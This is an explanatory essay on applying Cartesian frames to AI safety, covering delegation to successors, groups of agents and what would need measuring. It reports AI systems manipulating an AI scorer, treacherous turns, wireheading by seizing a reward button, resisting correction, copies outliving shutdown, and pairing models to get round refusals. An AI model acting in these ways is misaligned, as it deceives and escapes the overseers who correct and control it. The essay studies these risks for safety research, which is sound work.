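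This is a small version of what Demski and Garrabrant, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call a treacherous turn. A mesa-optimizer might do well in training only so that its developers keep it, while it watches for signs that training is over. A frame can contain a row for such a policy, but it does not show whether training would produce that policy.

The example also shows how a guarantee depends on what each part can do. Worker 2 can keep bad code out because, when it is sound, it catches every flaw. If worker 1 learns to write flaws that worker 2 misses, worker 2's matrix gains a column in which bad code goes live whatever worker 2 does. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it does not rely on its parts being about equally powerful. In a frame, one can check this by adding options for one part and seeing whether the others can still ensure what they could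 before.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model found such an option. A small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, was trained on 120 made-up documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models, then asked to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When it believed that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it believed that a person would do the scoring. The experiment shows that a model can use such an attack against its overseer without being instructed to, but not that models invent these attacks, since the documents had taught it the method.

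Some remedies depend on probabilities, which a Cartesian frame does not include. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-looking fraction of a trusted set of options instead of always taking the best-looking one. If a trusted method would pick a colluding policy once in a thousand times, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth would pick one at most once in a hundred times. A frame's matrix can include a colluding policy as a row, but it doesn't record how likely that row is to be chosen, so it can't express this bound.

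### Handing power to a successor

In robust delegation, the initial agent decides what its successor will be like, but the successor is far more intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant remark that each has all the power in some sense. Cartesian frames can describe this by treating the two as a team that first chooses the successor's design and then the successor's actions. Moving the successor's actions into the environment gives the initial agent's frame, and moving the choice of design into the environment gives the successor's frame. Both are multiplicative subagents of the team, like the part of Alice that decides whether to cook and the part that picks the dish.

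Demski and Garrabrant also argue that, for an embedded agent, there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time, because its future self is just another part of its environment. Garrabrant's account of time fits this well, since it treats a later self as a team member of the earlier one.

The theory makes one part of the problem easy to state. Let S be the property that the successor is switched off by a certain date. The initial agent keeps the power to switch the successor off if it can ensure S. It loses this guarantee if the successor has even one policy that disables the switch. Demski and Garrabrant use "corrigibility" for the harder problem of getting a successor to allow such corrections even though it has an incentive to resist. That incentive depends on the successor's goals, which the matrix does not include.

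The theorem that no agent both controls and observes a property also applies here. Demski and Garrabrant imagine designers who press a button whenever an AI system does something they like. A sufficiently capable system that maximises its reward would take control of the button, a failure known as wireheading. If the system can both force the button down and keep it up, it controls whether the button is pressed, so it cannot observe this in Garrabrant's sense. The system can then no longer use the button to learn what the designers want. The theorem shows what the designers lose, but it does not stop the system from preferring the button to their approval.

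One proposed fix is to have the system evaluate its plans with its current reward function, which would not rate highly a plan to tamper with the reward. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this makes the problem vanish after many other fixes fail. The designers still have to specify the right function. In a frame, a system with the fix and one without it could have the same rows and columns, because the fix changes which row the system prefers.

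The greater difficulty is that the successor can do things the initial agent cannot. Suppose a company builds an AI system that designs a drug no human could have designed. If the company's frame lists only what its staff could do unaided, no world in that frame contains the drug. The AI system is then not a subagent of the company, because every world in a subagent's matrix must also appear in the superagent's. To make it one, the modeler has to expand the company's frame to cover what the company and the system can do together, including everything the system might do.

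The initial agent delegates because it can't work out in advance everything its successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a route through a new city without planning each step. They ask how an agent can trust a successor to use its intelligence well without predicting exactly what it will do, a problem they call Vingean reflection. A modeler who could fill in the successor's whole matrix wouldn't need this kind of trust.

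The number of rows makes this problem worse. A row in a frame can be a policy that fixes a response to every observation. With 2 possible actions, there are 1,024 policies for 10 possible observations and more than a million for 20. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same concern about updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole policy before it observes anything. The agent's earlier, less capable self therefore has to choose from a much larger set than its later self.

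### What one would have to measure

Anyone filling in the worker's matrix for a real system would first have to decide what counts as an option. Rohin Shah points out that frames describe agency "from the inside" and cannot be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. A trained network with fixed settings and no randomness does one thing in each situation, so its frame has a single row, like the installed thermostat's.

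The modeler can add rows only by varying something, such as the network that training might have produced or the instructions a user might give to one finished network. The first choice gives a matrix about what could go wrong in training, and the second gives one about misuse. These matrices may differ a great deal, so the question "what can this model ensure?" has no answer until the modeler chooses between them.

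The next task is to find the outcome for every combination of row and column, including combinations that would never arise in normal use. Engineers can find some of these outcomes by experiment, for example by replacing worker 2 with a deliberately faulty model and recording what worker 1 does. They would also have to choose how much detail to record. If they record only approvals, no number of tests will distinguish good code from bad code.

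Even then, if we say that a worker ensures something, we are making a claim about every column, and tests cover only some of them. In an extreme example from Demski and Garrabrant, we want a program that prints only 1s, and we can run the program but cannot understand its code. Some programs of a given length print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be certain that a program is safe, we would have to watch it for as long as the slowest of these takes to print its first 0. As programs get longer, this waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. This is the worst case, and people who can inspect a model's internals may do better, but it shows that a long record of good behaviour can fall far short of a guarantee.

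The rows and columns must also be free to vary separately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents in a group may be copies of a single base model, which could reduce misalignment among them. In the software example, copying could also remove the protection that review provides. If both workers are copies that always behave alike, the columns in which exactly one of them is faulty describe situations that never happen. It would be more accurate to treat the shared model as one agent.

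| **The shared model** | either assignment |
|---|---|
| **sound** | good |
| **faulty** | bad |

This agent can ensure that bad code goes live, which neither worker could do alone. Engineers can test whether two copies actually behave alike, but modeling the workers with separate matrices assumes that they may behave differently.

Finally, most measurements of AI systems are success rates. Hammond and colleagues report an earlier study of people who combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. On the task of generating vulnerable code, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. This is strong evidence that a pair of models can do what neither does well alone. But in a frame, an option that works 43% of the time does not ensure success, so the theory would need probabilities to use this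 result.

The matrices in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper and in Garrabrant's sequence are small examples written by hand, on topics such as roads, snacks and umbrellas. They illustrate the definitions and don't come from measurements of trained models.

### Groups of AI agents

Which unit to describe matters more as AI systems work in groups. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a network of less capable agents. In their example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The agent asked for the report has a second agent search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then it writes the summary.

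Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising such a "patchwork" intelligence by whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. In terms of frames, it would be far too weak to require only that the group can ensure some property that no member can ensure. The software system already meets that condition. In a member's frame, the teammates belong to the environment and may do anything, including sabotage, so no single member can ensure good code, while the whole system can. Tomašev and colleagues instead compare the group with an agent that works by itself. Expressing that comparison in a member's frame requires assuming that the teammates do nothing, which means deleting every column in which they do something.

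Hammond and colleagues ask when a group has goals or abilities that its members lack. One example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted content, but together they could shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues would say that the group has a goal if this helps predict what the group does. As of February 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

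Neither work builds on Cartesian frames. Hammond and colleagues discuss formal approaches to goals that mostly use causal models, and suggest extending these to games with several agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose layered practical defences, including markets with rules for agents, monitoring, and human checks before an agent's output affects the outside world. In the software example, a human check would work like the coordinator's power to cancel a release.

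The theory does support one concern raised by Hammond and colleagues, that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. The button game showed that someone who fully knows each agent's frame may still not know what the group can do, so testing every member separately is not enough, however thorough the tests are.

The choice of unit also affects what it means to turn a system off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses "subagents" differently, to mean agents that an AI system creates, such as copies of its own code running on other machines. These may keep running after someone shuts down the original. A frame drawn around the original program would then have one row, "off", and the copies that were still acting would be part of its environment. A frame drawn around all the copies would show that the agent still had options.

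Which unit to analyze is now a practical question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators, found that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents joined one attack. An investigator could treat each agent, the attackers as a group, or the whole network as the unit.

An investigator can use Cartesian frames to write down and compare all of these choices, but not to determine which one best explains what happened. That would require knowing how the agents influenced one another and whether they would have changed course together if circumstances had changed.

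### Later work and assessments

A few researchers have taken the theory further. Ramana Kumar produced machine-checked proofs in HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. This guards against mistakes in a theory with many small lemmas, but it can't show that the definitions suit real agents. Stuart Armstrong related frames to his own "generalised models". *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, also assumes a boundary between agent and environment, but it doesn't build on frames. It extends a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees only part of the state of the world. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* builds on frames and uses a looser notion of control.

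Shah welcomed the theory's precision about where to draw the line around an agent, but his warning that it would not identify the agents inside a neural network still applies. His first example is a frame in which the agent is the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. He chose an unnatural case so that readers would focus on the underlying rule. The atmosphere can ensure that the climate is not cool, yet Shah stresses that nobody should model it as an agent. Similarly, writing a frame for one layer of a network would not be evidence that the layer makes choices.

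Alignment may also not need this kind of theory. Demski and Garrabrant describe their problems as basic puzzles about how agents work, and hope that solving them will help developers understand their systems while relying less on trial and error. They do not claim that future AI systems will fail by reasoning badly about counterfactuals or about themselves. Their hope is modest and hard to test, because a concept can improve an engineer's thinking without appearing in any finished system.

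In the software example, an ordinary game table would also have shown that the coordinator cannot keep bad code out. Frames add general results about moving the boundary between agent and environment, for example that no member gains control when its teammates are moved into its environment. These results are most useful for systems with too many parts to check every grouping by hand, but the matrices for those systems are also the hardest to fill in.
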